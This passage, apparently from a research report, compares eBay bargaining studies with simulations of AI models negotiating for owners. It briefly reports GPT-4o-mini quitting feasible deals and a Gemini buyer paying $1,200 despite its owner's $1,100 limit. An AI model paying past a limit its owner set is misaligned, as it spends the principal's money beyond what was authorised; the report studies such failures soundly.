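
Freyberger and Larsen (2021), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, used eBay offers to bound the most buyers would pay and the least sellers would accept, under several sets of assumptions. Stronger assumptions, for example that buyers who value an item more make higher offers, give narrower bounds. For the median product, they estimate that bargaining fails in 43 percent of cases where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

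That implies a feasible deal rate of 57 percent, far below the 90 percent or more that most models achieve in simulations. But the difference is weak evidence that models bargain better than people, because an eBay buyer can negotiate over a similar item elsewhere, forget to reply or change their mind. In most simulations, the models have nothing else to do and no reason to leave early.

The same methods could help analyse marketplaces where models do the trading, but their assumptions are less likely to hold there. In the tests against a program, GPT-4o-mini often quit feasible negotiations. An economist who assumed those exits were rational would conclude that many of the scenarios were infeasible, and would overestimate the model's deal rate. A Gemini buyer with a limit of $1,100 once paid $1,200. The economist would infer a limit of at least $1,200 and mistake the loss for a gain. Stronger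 models make fewer of these mistakes, but their choices still reflect their beliefs about their owners, which were often wrong in Project Swap.
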